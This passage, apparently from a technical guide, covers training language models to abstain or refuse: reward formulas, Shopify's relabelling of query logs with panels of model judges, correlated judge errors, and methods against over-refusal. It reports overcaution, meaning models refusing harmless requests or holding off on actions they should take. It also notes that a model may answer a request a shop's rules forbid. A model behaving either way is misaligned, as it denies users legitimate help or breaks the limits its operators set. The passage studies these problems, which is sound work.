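When the model nearly always abstains, *p*_S and *p*_E are both close to 0, so both terms are close to 0 too. Training then barely moves the model towards solving anything, even if success would earn far more reward.

Arora and colleagues therefore maximise a different quantity:

(1 − *c*) log *p*_S + *c* log(1 − *p*_E).

The first part rewards success and the second rewards avoiding errors. The gradient becomes

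(1 − *c*) *g*_S − *c* [*p*_E / (1 − *p*_E)] *g*_E,

in which *p*_S no longer multiplies the first term. The push towards success therefore remains even when success is rare. Take a simple model that has one adjustable number for each outcome, with *c* at 0.4 and success and error each at 1%. The push on the number for success is about 0.006 under the ordinary objective and 0.59 under the logarithmic one.

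The logarithms also change which behaviour is best. Suppose the model solves a problem with probability *q* when it tries. To maximise the average reward, it should always try if *q* is above *c* and never if *q* is below *c*. Under the logarithmic objective, it should still always try above *c*, but below *c* it should try with probability (1 − *c*) / (1 − *q*). If *c* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.05, that is about 21% of the time. Some of these attempts will be wrong, but they let the model keep practising hard problems.

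In training, the method samples *N* responses to each problem and counts the successes, *N*_S, and the abstentions, *N*_A. An abstention gets a weight of *c* / (*N*_S + *N*_A + ε), where ε is a small constant that stops the weights from becoming too large. A success gets the same weight plus (1 − *c*) / (*N*_S + ε), and an error gets 0. Suppose 32 responses consist of one success, 25 abstentions and six errors, with *c* at 0.4 and ε at 1. The success gets about 21 times the weight of an abstention, compared with 2.5 times under the ordinary reward.

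This works only if the sample contains a success. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, a sample of 32 responses will contain no success about 72% of the time. The proofs cover the exact gradient, not estimates from samples. In the maze, the method also collapsed at *c* = 0.8 with 16 or 32 samples, but not with 64.

### Results on maths, other questions and a game

For the main test, Arora and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on maths problems with five values of *c* from 0 to 0.8. They added a sentence to each problem telling the model how cautious to be, from always attempting an answer to avoiding guesses. On AIME, a difficult maths competition for school students, errors fell from 79.1% at the least cautious setting to 8.9% at the most cautious, while success fell by 3.1 percentage points.

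If the model never abstained at the least cautious setting, its success rate fell from 20.9% to 17.8% when it was more cautious. Because it could solve few of the problems to begin with, that drop means it lost about one in seven of its correct answers. But the share of the answers it gave that were right rose from about 21% to 67%, which is probably a good tradeoff for a user who can't check them.

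An alternative is to keep the ordinary method and adjust *c* during training so that it stays below the model's current success rate. This failed on the same maths data. The 4-billion-parameter model at first abstained from up to about 30% of problems, but had almost stopped after about 850 updates.

The researchers then tested the maths-trained model on 8,220 questions sampled from AbstentionBench. Its average F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of abstentions that were correct), rose from 0.472 at *c* = 0.2 to 0.677 at *c* = 0.8, while a similar chat model scored 0.590. This is some evidence that the caution carries over to other subjects. However, the gain from good judgement could be small, because 44.7% of the sampled questions were unanswerable and a model that abstained from everything would score about 0.62 on the pooled questions. That comparison is rough, since the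 reported scores are averages over datasets.

In Minesweeper, rewarding caution sometimes also improved success. Clearing the board counted as success, hitting a mine as an error, and surviving until the turns ran out as abstaining.

| Reward for surviving (*c*) | Success | Error |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 67.4% | 17.0% |
| **0.25** | 66.0% | 13.4% |
| **0.5** | 77.4% | 6.0% |
| **0.75** | 73.6% | 5.6% |

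Without a reward for surviving, the model made far more errors near the end of the game, when a risky move was its only chance of earning anything. Arora and colleagues suggest that learning to survive also led the model to positions that were easier to finish from. The results don't improve steadily with *c*, so finding the best value for another task would take some searching. The language models had at most 4 billion parameters, and the researchers didn't test coding or other long agent tasks.

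### Impossible tasks and what the method misses

A developer can also include deliberately impossible tasks, such as problems with a necessary fact removed. Declining these is always right, so it can earn the full reward without any estimate of the model's ability. *Abstain-R1* (2026) does this with maths. It first fine-tunes a 3-billion-parameter model on examples with written reasoning, then uses reinforcement learning on a dataset that includes problems altered to have no answer. The aim is for the model to decline and then clarify the problem. The training data also needs solvable tasks, or the model would earn the highest reward by refusing everything.

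Abstention learned this way can depend heavily on the prompt. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half of the training prompts told the model to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer. When the researchers removed that instruction from the test prompts, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. Arora and colleagues' model always had a sentence about caution in its prompt, so it could behave quite differently without one.

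Sampled labels and rewards both need a way to check success, which maths problems have but many requests to a shop don't. A check that accepts any query that runs would reward the empty list returned for "customers who are doctors", just as a weak success filter would keep it. Comparing the returned list with a correct one would catch the mistake, but someone has to prepare the correct lists and mark the requests for which no correct list exists.

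Even with a perfect check, the method finds only requests that the model gets wrong. It could teach the assistant to refuse the request for doctors, because every query would fail, but the assistant might say it is unsure instead of explaining that the shop doesn't store occupations. The model can easily produce a correct list of everyone who has bought a pregnancy test, so it would earn the full reward for answering a request that the shop's rules forbid.

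## Combining refusal examples with production logs

A model also has to learn to handle ordinary requests, and the production log has plenty of those, so a developer eventually has to combine the log with the refusal examples. Shopify first tried fine-tuning on a single file that added about 600 ordinary requests and 602 refusals, prepared by an outside labelling company, to its tens of thousands of logged queries. The model improved only slightly.

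### Conflicting labels

According to Shopify, the result was poor because the annotators had labelled some requests as impossible even though the log had a query for the same or a similar request.

Supervised fine-tuning can't settle such a conflict, because it makes every response in the data more likely. If a request appears *m* times with a query and *k* times with a refusal, the model fits the data best when it refuses with probability

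*k* / (*m* + *k*).

Suppose the log has nine copies of "customers who are doctors", each paired with a query, and the annotators added one refusal for the same request. A model that fits this data best would refuse the request 10% of the time, and a system that always gives the most likely response would never refuse it. Including 20 copies of the refusal instead of one would raise the refusal rate to 20 / 29, or 69%. But a developer who doesn't know which labels are wrong would also copy the mistaken refusals.

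Conflicts can arise because the success filter passed a bad query, in which case the refusal is right, or because an annotator wrongly called a request impossible. The shop may also have added a field after one of the labels was made. Or the planner may have looked up missing information for one merchant and not for the other, so both labels were right at the time. A simple rule, such as always trusting the annotators, would resolve some of these conflicts incorrectly.

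*Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn* (2026) describes a more careful remedy. The researchers find pairs of very similar examples with contradictory labels and ask other language models which label is correct. They delete an example if the models judge its label wrong. If both labels seem right, they keep both examples but never put them in the same mini-batch (the small group of examples used for one update of the weights). Separating the examples reduced errors on them. Separation would probably help less with refusals, where a developer can often remove the contradiction by including the shop's list of fields with each request.

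The merged data may also have contained too few refusals. If the log had 30,000 queries, the 602 refusals would make up about 2% of the total. But Larson and colleagues' classifiers improved markedly with a similar share of out-of-scope requests, so rarity probably doesn't fully explain the result.

### How Shopify relabelled its log

Instead of paying for more annotation, Shopify used the 1,200 or so labelled requests as a seed set for labelling the rest. The process had five steps:

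1. Shopify chose four leading language models, which it doesn't name, as judges.
2. It showed each judge some requests from the seed set with their correct labels. This was meant to make the judges follow the annotators' decisions instead of guessing what data Shopify stores.
3. The judges went through the whole training set and sorted requests into the four categories described earlier: missing capability, wrong skill, ambiguous, and solvable with more context.
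4. Shopify accepted a label only if all four judges gave the same verdict for consistent reasons.
5. It fine-tuned the model on the relabelled data.

Ambiguous requests became examples of asking for clarification, and impossible ones became examples of refusal. For solvable requests, the pipeline checked the original label and either kept or replaced it.

Relabelling removes contradictions and also adds refusal examples with requests in merchants' own words. When the judges recognise "customers who are doctors" as impossible, an example with a bad answer that the success filter missed becomes a refusal example. The log can supply many more refusals this way than the original 602, although Shopify doesn't say how many it found.

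Judges need to agree on the reason for a refusal because that reason determines the response. If a merchant asks for "last month's sales to doctors", one judge might label the request "wrong skill" and another "missing capability", and the model would learn a different response from each label.

Shopify says the judges often disagreed. It dropped those examples because it would rather miss a valid refusal than mislabel a legitimate request, so it probably lost many borderline cases. It also says a person should decide when four models can't agree, but the pipeline it describes has no such step.

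### Shopify's results

The customer-list skill's evaluation score rose from 0.619 for the original model, which had not been trained on refusals, to 0.798 for the model trained on the relabelled data. Shopify warns that part of this gain would come from adding any refusals at all, so its second comparison is more informative. When the same starting model was trained on each dataset, the direct merge scored 0.762 and the relabelled data 0.798.

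Shopify says that the second comparison started from a model that had already learned something about refusing, so the gains found by subtraction, 0.143 for the first 602 refusals and another 0.036 for the relabelling, may not be additive. That starting point may also explain how the merged data could bring "limited improvement" and still produce a score well above the original model's.

The gain of 0.036 can't be credited entirely to resolving conflicts either, because relabelling probably also increased the number of refusals. A third model, trained on the merged data with the conflicting log entries deleted, would have helped to separate the two effects.

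Shopify doesn't say how many requests its tests used. If each score is the share of requests the model handled correctly, and the two models answered separate samples, each sample would need about 1,000 requests before a gap of 0.036 was clearly larger than chance would explain. Fewer might be enough if both models answered the same requests.

In a manual check, the new model had a "refusal accuracy" of 86.3% and a "false positive rate" of 4.6%. Shopify doesn't define these terms, but they are probably the share of impossible requests the model refused and the share of possible requests it wrongly refused. What these rates mean in practice depends on how many real requests are impossible.

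Each judge agreed with the seed labels almost 90% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa above 0.75. These figures are consistent, since chance agreement on a balanced yes-or-no label is 50%, and 90% accuracy would then give a kappa of 0.80. Shopify doesn't say whether it scored the judges on examples it had already shown them. Doing so could inflate the result of a small test, but it would matter little if Shopify showed them a handful of examples and tested them on all 1,200.

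All of these figures come from Shopify, and nobody outside the company appears to have checked them. The judges' scores measure only how well the judges reproduce the annotators' decisions, so a judge would score higher by copying any systematic mistake the annotators made.

### How much a unanimous vote is worth

Suppose four judges each label requests as possible or impossible, each is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All four are right on 0.9⁴ = 65.61% of requests and all four are wrong on 0.1⁴ = 0.01%. They therefore all agree on about 66% of requests, and about 0.015% of the labels they agree on are wrong.

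Now suppose the judges share a blind spot. For example, Shopify might have released a new query feature after all four models were trained, so every judge labels requests for it as impossible. If the blind spot covers 5% of requests, each judge's error rate on the other 95% must be 5.26% to keep its overall accuracy at 90%. All four judges are then right on 0.95 × 0.9474⁴ = 76.5% of requests and wrong on just over 5%. They agree more often than before, on about 82% of requests, but about 6% of the accepted labels are wrong.

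A looser rule would accept a label when at least three of the four judges agree:

| Rule | Accepted, unrelated errors | Wrong among accepted | Accepted, shared blind spot | Wrong among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One judge** | 100% | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| **Three of four agree** | 95.1% | 0.39% | 98.6% | 5.1% |
| **All four agree** | 65.6% | 0.015% | 81.5% | 6.1% |

Requiring all four judges to agree is by far the safest rule when their errors are unrelated. If they share the blind spot, it is slightly worse than requiring three out of four, because it discards correct labels and still keeps every mistake the judges have in common.

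The error rate among refusal examples can also be much higher than the overall error rate. In the earlier worked example, the success filter kept 8,768 pairs, of which 120 involved impossible requests. If the judges' errors were unrelated, they would unanimously recognise about 79 of the 120 and mislabel about one possible request as impossible. If the blind spot covered 5% of each kind of request, they would recognise about 92 impossible requests but also mislabel about 432 possible ones. More than four in five of the new refusal examples would then be wrong, although the error rate over all accepted labels would still be 6%.

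This assumes that the judges are as likely to share a mistake about a possible request as about an impossible one. If their shared mistakes are mostly to label impossible requests as possible, they will create few false refusals. A balanced seed set like Shopify's could show which mistake is more common, but Shopify reports only overall agreement. Toloka, which labelled the seed set, says unnecessary refusals were one of two main faults behind poor responses from Shopify's customer-list and analytics skills, but it doesn't connect these refusals to the judges' labels.

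### How often language models make the same mistakes

On other tasks, models share errors far more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had made them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a figure of 87% for models that failed the same legal question. Splitting refusals into several categories therefore catches fewer mistakes than it would if judges picked wrong categories at random, because judges that are wrong often choose the same one.

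Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how often a unanimous vote is wrong. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people. All nine models gave the same label for 319 pairs, and 9.1% of those labels were wrong. Kohli calculates that if the judges had been independent, about 0.02% of their unanimous labels would have been wrong.

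The vote was still informative, because the majority label was right 90.9% of the time when all nine models agreed and only 63.1% when at least one disagreed. The sentence pairs were also hard to label. People often disagreed about them too, and single models were wrong on 28% to 36%. Whether Shopify stores a particular fact is a much clearer question, so Shopify's judges may share fewer mistakes.

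A standard formula expresses the overlap as a number of independent judges. Let ρ be the average correlation between two judges' errors, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 that they are identical. Then *k* judges provide about as much information as

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. In Kohli's main test ρ was 0.39, which makes nine judges worth about 2.2, and four judges with the same correlation would be worth about 1.8. Adding more judges of the same kind can never raise the figure above 1/ρ, or about 2.6.

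Choosing models from different companies didn't solve the problem, since the pair with the most similar errors was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the models to reason before answering raised the correlation to 0.46, so requiring judges to agree on their reasons may not make their votes more independent.

Newer models also tend to be wrong together. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses for 400 prompts. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, close to the accuracy Shopify reports for its judges. But when one was wrong, another was wrong too 64% of the time, 7.7 times as often as independence would predict. By the formula, the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

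The researchers also added three Gemini models, making six judges in total. At least five of the six were wrong on 14 of the 400 prompts, or 3.5%. Six independent judges with the same average accuracy would do this on fewer than one prompt in 10,000. The 5% blind spot in the example above is therefore plausible, at least for this kind of task.

Part of the overlap comes from difficult items that most models get wrong. But ten judgments from smaller open models were wrong on fewer than half of these 14 prompts on average, so the prompts weren't simply impossible. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of frontier models and those of smaller open models. Adding five open judges to the six frontier ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. Requiring all the judges to agree would block many correct labels, though, because the open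 models were right only about 66% of the time.

### Unanimous labels for refusals

*CompOrca* (2026) is the closest test to Shopify's task. Glass and Miron labelled all 4.23 million examples in OpenOrca, a public fine-tuning dataset. One language model, LongCat-2.0, read each request and response five times and decided whether the response delivered what the user had asked for. Most of the responses that didn't were refusals, including statements that a passage didn't contain the answer.

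Each pass flagged about 3% of the dataset as refusals in this sense, but all five agreed on only 1.28%. Glass and Miron then compared 450 of the labels with human judgments. Unanimous labels were right for 146 of 150 responses labeled as having complied (97.3%), but for only 130 of 150 labeled as not having complied (86.7%). As in the worked example, unanimous labels were less reliable for the rare class.

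A single pass agreed with the human labels on 83.3% of the sample. All five passes gave the same label on only 300 of the 450 examples, and those unanimous labels agreed with the human labels 92.0% of the time. The score rose because the other examples were dropped, not because the labels improved. Shopify's panel also only decides which labels to keep, because any of its four judges would have given a unanimous label alone.

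Humans judged 107 of the 150 disputed examples in the sample to be refusals. Glass and Miron chose these examples to cover every possible split of the five votes, so the proportion may differ in the whole dataset. Still, the result suggests that dropping disputed examples can remove a disproportionate number of refusals.

Asking four different judges can expose disagreements about definitions that repeating one judge may not. When Glass and Miron gave the same instructions to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it agreed with only 19.5% of the unanimous refusal labels. Most of the disputes concerned responses saying that the input didn't support an answer, which DeepSeek-V4-Flash usually counted as fulfilling the request. A panel containing both models would have discarded about four-fifths of these labels. Shopify's seed examples and exclusive categories should help prevent such disagreements, but its judges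 had the harder task of deciding whether a refusal was needed instead of just recognising one.

Agreement between repeated answers can be very weak evidence that they are correct on harder questions. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) collected sets of 50 answers to graduate-level science questions from GPT-4.1, an older model. When at least 80% of the answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

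### Weighted votes and human review

One alternative to unanimity is to give better judges more influence. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) shows that a simple majority is the best way to combine votes when all the models are equally accurate. Otherwise, more accurate models should get more weight. For independent yes-or-no votes, the best weight for a model with accuracy *x* is log(*x* / (1 − *x*)), so one judge with 90% accuracy counts as much as two with 75%. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) reports that learned weights raised accuracy from 59.7% to 72.6% in a simulation where independent judges differed in quality.

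Shopify would probably gain little from weighting because its four judges were all about 90% accurate and would get similar weights. Weighting also can't correct a mistake that every judge makes. Kohli tested weighted votes and a method that estimates each judge's error rates without knowing the right answers. The best of these closed only 11% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. Hossain and colleagues tried two methods that discount overlapping votes, and neither beat a simple majority vote on a pooled set of fact-checking tasks.

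It may be simpler to find the best judge and use it alone. Kohli's best model matched the nine-model majority on one set of sentence pairs and beat it on two others. On a test of choosing between responses, it scored 95.5% and the majority scored 92.7%. In the Colombian law test, the best model scored 90.5% and a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. A developer needs trusted labels to identify the best judge, but a seed set like Shopify's already supplies them. But these comparisons required a label for every item, so they don't show that one judge could replace a panel that is allowed to leave difficult requests unlabelled.

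A person can add information that the models lack. *Double Triangle Annotation* (Yi, 2026) describes a system in which two models transcribe entries from old French medical directories. The system accepts an entry when the models agree and sends it to a person when they don't. In the final dataset, the models agreed on more than 85% of 13,595 fields, and people settled the rest.

Yi's method assumes that two models will rarely make the same mistake, which is more reasonable for transcription than for refusals. Two wrong transcriptions will often differ because a model can misspell a doctor's name in many ways, but two judges that both get a yes-or-no label wrong will always agree because the label has only one wrong value.

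Reviewing every dispute may also take too long. With 30,000 requests and four independent judges who are each right 90% of the time, people would have to settle about 10,300 disputes, which would take about 170 hours at one a minute. Using two such judges would leave about 5,400 disputes, but about 1.2% of the labels they agreed on would be wrong.

*LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) offers a way to choose which labels to review, in a study of content moderation. The system estimates the probability *s* that a model's label is correct and compares the cost of a human review with that of an undetected mistake. If reviewers are always right, a review is worthwhile when

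(1 − *s*) × cost of a mistake > cost of a review.

For example, if a review costs 50 cents and a bad training label does $5 of damage, the developer should review any label with more than a 10% chance of being wrong. The cost of one bad label is hard to estimate. In an experiment by Hossain and colleagues with small models, wrong labels that survived the vote weakened the trained model's preference for better responses only when at least 20% of the original labels were wrong. The model's accuracy at choosing those responses didn't clearly change.

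Estimates of *s* based on the judges' agreement will miss errors that all the judges make, so people also need to check some of the unanimous labels. Yi's system sends a random sample of them to a reviewer. If 6% of the accepted labels are wrong, a sample of 100 will contain about six errors and has a 0.2% chance of containing none. A developer should sample the refusal labels separately, because 100 random labels from a dataset like OpenOrca would include only one or two refusals.

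Toloka says that Shopify makes similar checks in its wider labelling work. Each week, Shopify's staff review a sample of the annotators' labels and trace every disagreement to its cause. The sample starts large and shrinks while agreement remains high. Toloka also used annotators who couldn't see the verdicts of the judge that grades the customer-list skill. The judge's average accuracy across the classes of verdict rose from 75% to 89% in a month after changes to its prompt. Toloka was describing its own service to potential customers, so this is weak evidence about the size of the gain. But hiding the verdicts is a sensible precaution, because annotators who see them may simply agree with them.

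## Keeping the model from refusing too much

Correctly labeled refusal examples can still lead a model to refuse requests it should answer. A model trained to refuse "customers who are doctors" may also refuse "customers who are newsletter subscribers", which the shop can easily list. It may have learned to associate refusal with wording shared by the refusal examples, such as "customers who are", or it may have become more likely to refuse in general, and these two problems need different fixes.

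### Why refusals spill over

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) examines the wording that harmful and harmless requests share. It defines a refusal trigger as what remains of a harmful training request after the openly harmful words are deleted. For example, deleting "breaking into" from "write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house" leaves the request for a step-by-step guide and the mention of a house, both of which training has paired with a refusal. The researchers used GPT-4o to extract these triggers. In models' internal activations, harmless requests that a model refused were closer to the triggers than harmless requests it answered. This is consistent with the triggers causing the refusals, but doesn't prove it.

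There is also some evidence that safety fine-tuning makes refusals more likely in general. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) tracked how likely Qwen2.5-1.5B was to give one of a fixed set of refusals during this training. For an ordinary prompt, the probability reached about 10% in the early and middle stages. A model that always gives its most likely response wouldn't refuse at 10%, but a small change to the prompt could make it refuse. The model is very small, so the figure shows only that the effect exists.

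The same paper's analysis includes a term, *K*(*x*′, *x*), for how similarly the model processes two prompts at a given point in training. In an analysis of this kind, training on a refusal of *x* also changes the response to *x*′, and the change is larger when the two prompts are more similar. The answerable requests that most resemble the refused ones are therefore most at risk of being refused too.

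### How many refusals are enough

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of adding more refusals to the training data. They fine-tuned three early open models on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus between 100 and 2,000 safety examples. The unsafe requests came from a collection of attempts to provoke a chatbot into harmful answers, and GPT-3.5 wrote the safe responses, most of which were refusals.

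Responses became less harmful with only 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 (2.4% to 4.8% of the training data) were enough for a substantial improvement. For the main model, scores on three standard tests of general ability fell by at most 0.6 points.

The model trained with 2,000 safety examples gave overcautious responses to more than half of 50 harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" The prompts came from an early version of XSTest, a set written to catch false refusals. The model still answered ordinary instructions, so a developer who tested only those would have missed the problem. This pattern suggests that words like "shoot" triggered the overcautious responses more than a general readiness to refuse did. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the training data had too few harmless requests of this kind.

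A second result suggests that the models learned the form of the safety examples as well as their meaning. Models trained on safety examples phrased as questions ("How do I break into a house?") complied with harmful instructions ("Write a guide to breaking into a house") more often than models trained on examples phrased as instructions. A shop's refusal data should therefore include commands, questions and fragments, because merchants type all three.

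These models are now very old, and 50 prompts is a small test. So the finding that a few hundred varied examples can have a large effect is more useful than the exact number, 2,000, that was too many.

### False refusals in current models

Recent models still refuse too much in some settings. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) tested 30 combinations of model and settings on deciding whether to proceed with an action or hold off. The models held off in 28.1% of cases where they should have proceeded, and proceeded in only 1.0% of cases where they should have held off. The mix of scenarios partly explains the gap, since 51 of the 106 test for needless refusals and only 25 test for the opposite mistake.

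Models can differ widely in how often they refuse the same requests. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) built *RefusalBench*, a biology test unrelated to the one of the same name by Muhamed and colleagues. It has 47 sets of three protein-design requests. The task is the same within each set, but the target protein varies from a harmless human protein to a toxin or a protein from a dangerous pathogen. In May 2026, refusal rates ranged from under 1% for some models to almost 95% for Kimi K2.6.

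A high refusal rate doesn't show good judgement, so the researchers also calculated Youden's *J*, which is the refusal rate on the riskiest tier minus the rate on the harmless tier. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, although it ranked seventh by overall refusals. Claude Opus 4.7 was no better than earlier versions at detecting risky requests, and its score was 65% lower, apparently because it refused more harmless requests.

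The score counts every refusal on the riskiest tier as correct, which is debatable because those requests describe legitimate research. The refusals may also come from outside the model. Nearly all of Anthropic's refusals had the same stated reason, and the researchers attribute them more to the company's access path than to the model's weights. A developer building on such a service can't remove those refusals by changing the training data.

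### Contrast examples

The most direct way to keep the model from relying on surface cues is to add contrast examples. If the training data pairs "customers born in Toronto" with a refusal and "customers living in Toronto" with a query, the word "Toronto" no longer predicts the response, and the model has to use the rest of the sentence.

For each refusal, a developer can easily search a shop's log for successful requests with similar wording. Someone should check the results, because the closest matches to "customers who are doctors" may include other impossible requests that the success filter missed.

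Contrast examples for policy refusals are harder to find, since they need to look harmful without being so. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, generate them with four models in a loop:

1. A generator rewrites a seed request to make it look riskier.
2. A guard, which is a safety classifier, labels the new request. If the guard isn't alarmed, the generator tries again.
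3. A judge decides whether a request that alarmed the guard is really harmful. If it is, the generator revises it using the judge's comments.
4. A response writer answers the harmless parts and either avoids the risky parts or gives safe guidance about them.

The researchers made 1,200 contrast examples this way and combined them with 1,200 harmful requests paired with safe responses. To see what each half contributed, they also trained the same Llama model on 2,400 examples of only one kind. The rates below are averages over several safety tests and five tests of false refusals.

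| Training data | Unsafe responses | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful requests only** | 2.1% | 56.5% |
| **Contrast examples only** | 27.4% | 18.1% |
| **Half of each** | 4.4% | 27.7% |

Replacing half of the harmful requests with contrast examples roughly halved false refusals but added about two unsafe responses per hundred. The remaining false refusal rate of 27.7% was measured on requests chosen because they tend to trigger refusals, so the rate on everyday requests should be much lower.

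The mix also compared well with WildJailbreak, a larger dataset of 262,000 examples that includes its own contrast examples. The average false-refusal rates on Llama were almost equal, and the mix led to fewer unsafe responses. But the results on individual false-refusal tests differed widely. The model trained on WildJailbreak refused only 6.4% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, against 34.8% for the model trained on the mix. On FalseReject, the model trained on the mix refused 10.5%, against 48.7% for the WildJailbreak model, though the mix's design drew on FalseReject's method.

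A safety reviewer checked 200 of the generated requests and judged 91% of them both harmless and likely to provoke a refusal. But the generator, judge and response writer were all Gemini 3.0 Flash. If that model misclassifies a harmful request as harmless, the judge may accept it and the response writer may answer it. The resulting example would train the developer's model to answer harmful requests.

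### The mixing ratio

Contrast examples do less about a general readiness to refuse, which depends partly on how common refusals are in the training data. Suppose refusals make up a share *q* of the training data, and impossible requests make up a share π of real use. If the model learns from its data that a request is impossible with probability *p*, the odds that apply in real use are

[*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [π / (1 − π)] / [*q* / (1 − *q*)].

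Take a vague request that the model considers 80% likely to be impossible after training on equal numbers of refusals and answers. If only 5% of real requests are impossible, the odds fall from 4 to 4/19, or a probability of about 17%. The model would refuse a request that it could probably carry out. (The formula assumes that each kind of request looks the same in training as in use.)

The developer can reduce the share of refusals in the data or require a higher *p* before the model refuses. In this example, a request is more likely than not to be impossible only if *p* exceeds 95%. Neither change has much effect on clear cases, where *p* is close to 0 or 1.

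A low share of refusals also has a drawback: the model sees fewer reasons for refusing, though more varied examples can partly make up for this. Li and colleagues chose 1,200 harmful requests to cover as many safety-related patterns in a model's activations as possible for their length. Training on these requests reduced unsafe responses to 17.3% on one set of disguised harmful requests, compared with 24.3% for training on 1,200 requests picked at random.

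No published ratio is right for every product. Bianchi and colleagues got most of the benefit with refusals below 5% of the data, while Ross and colleagues' tool-using models did best with two tool calls for each refusal or follow-up question. It makes sense to train at several ratios and compare refusal recall and the false-refusal rate at each.

### Preference pairs

Preference training needs the same balance. If a refusal is the chosen response for "customers born in Toronto", it should be the rejected one for "customers living in Toronto". Training on only the first kind of pair favors refusals without ever penalizing unnecessary ones.

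A model may still refuse too often when its preference data includes both refusals and tool calls as chosen responses. The larger model in When2Call did so after preference training, even though tool calls were the most common chosen response. The choice of rejected response probably matters too. A pair with a correct query as the chosen response and a badly formed one as the rejected response teaches the model to write better queries, but not when to refuse.

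### How the refusal is worded

The responses can also cause false refusals. A typical refusal starts with a stock statement ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") and then gives a reason. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, separated the two parts. They took 256 of Bianchi and colleagues' safety examples, had a language model rewrite the responses in several forms, and added 1,024 ordinary instructions. They trained separate copies of four small models on each form.

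The table gives results for two of the models. The first two columns show how often they properly answered the harmless prompts in XSTest, and the last two show how often they complied with a set of malicious instructions.

| Form of the refusals in training | Llama, harmless | Mistral, harmless | Llama, malicious | Mistral, malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Statement, then reason** | 39% | 49% | 2% | 0% |
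| **Statement only** | 48% | 56% | 2% | 1% |
| **Reason only** | 71% | 75% | 6% | 6% |
| **Reason in general terms** | 66% | 69% | 2% | 3% |
| **Reason that names the request** | 80% | 83% | 5% | 8% |

Removing the stock statement greatly reduced false refusals, and giving a specific reason, such as "counterfeiting money is illegal" rather than "this kind of behaviour is illegal", reduced them further. Compliance with malicious instructions at least doubled for both models, though the rise was small in absolute terms. On four other safety tests, which included disguised requests, the reason-only models were as safe as those trained on the usual form.

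Moving the statement from the start to the end of the response also raised Llama's score on the harmless prompts, from 39% to 60%. One explanation is that a fixed opening lets the model commit to a response based on a few alarming words in the request, while giving a reason about counterfeiting makes it connect the response to what the user wants.

Refusal wording is only part of the cause, since any repeated template seems to encourage the shortcut. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every reason, Llama answered only 44% of the harmless prompts, compared with 71% for reasons alone. Using 15 different refusal statements instead of one raised the score, but only to 55%.

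In another experiment, the researchers added the refusal statement only when the training request contained a particular word, such as "shoot". The resulting model answered 72% of harmless prompts containing "shoot", down from 88%, and answered those about killing and stealing as often as before. Other words had weaker effects. The rate fell from 64% to 52% for "steal", and from 82% to 76% for "kill", which is a drop of three prompts out of 50. The result for "money" is unclear because the model answered far fewer of those prompts whichever word the researchers chose.

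Reasons alone also led to fewer false refusals than statements when the researchers put example exchanges in a base model's prompt instead of training it.

All of this concerns harmful requests and small models, but it suits capability refusals well. "The shop doesn't record customers' occupations" is a complete response without an apology. But the planner that receives this response may need a fixed code to recognise it as a refusal, and a code at the start could act as a template. Putting the code after the reason would be a sensible precaution and easy to test.

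### Partial answers instead of policy refusals

For policy refusals, OpenAI has moved away from choosing between full compliance and refusal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the training method the company used for GPT-5. In one example, two questions asked for the same details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance, but the earlier model o3 answered the technical-sounding one in full and refused the blunter one. It had learned to decide by inferring the user's intent, which the wording concealed.

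The new method judges the response instead. Supervised examples first teach the model to choose between a direct answer, a partial answer that stays within the rules (a "safe completion"), and a refusal that offers alternatives. Reinforcement learning then gives each response a reward of

*r* = *h* × *s*,

where *h* is helpfulness and *s* is compliance with the policy, both between 0 and 1. Helpfulness includes useful alternatives as well as doing what the user asked.

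If a merchant wants to advertise prams to everyone who has bought a pregnancy test, providing the full list might score 1 for helpfulness but 0 for compliance, giving a reward of 0. A bare refusal with a helpfulness of 0.1 would get a reward of 0.1, while a refusal that offers to write a pram promotion for all customers might get 0.6. This scoring therefore encourages the model to look for permitted ways to help, which a reward for refusing correctly wouldn't do.

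Multiplying the scores allows trade-offs between helpfulness and compliance. A fully helpful answer with a compliance score of 0.5 scores higher than a fully compliant one with a helpfulness score of 0.4. For a rule with no exceptions, a developer should give every violation a compliance score of 0.

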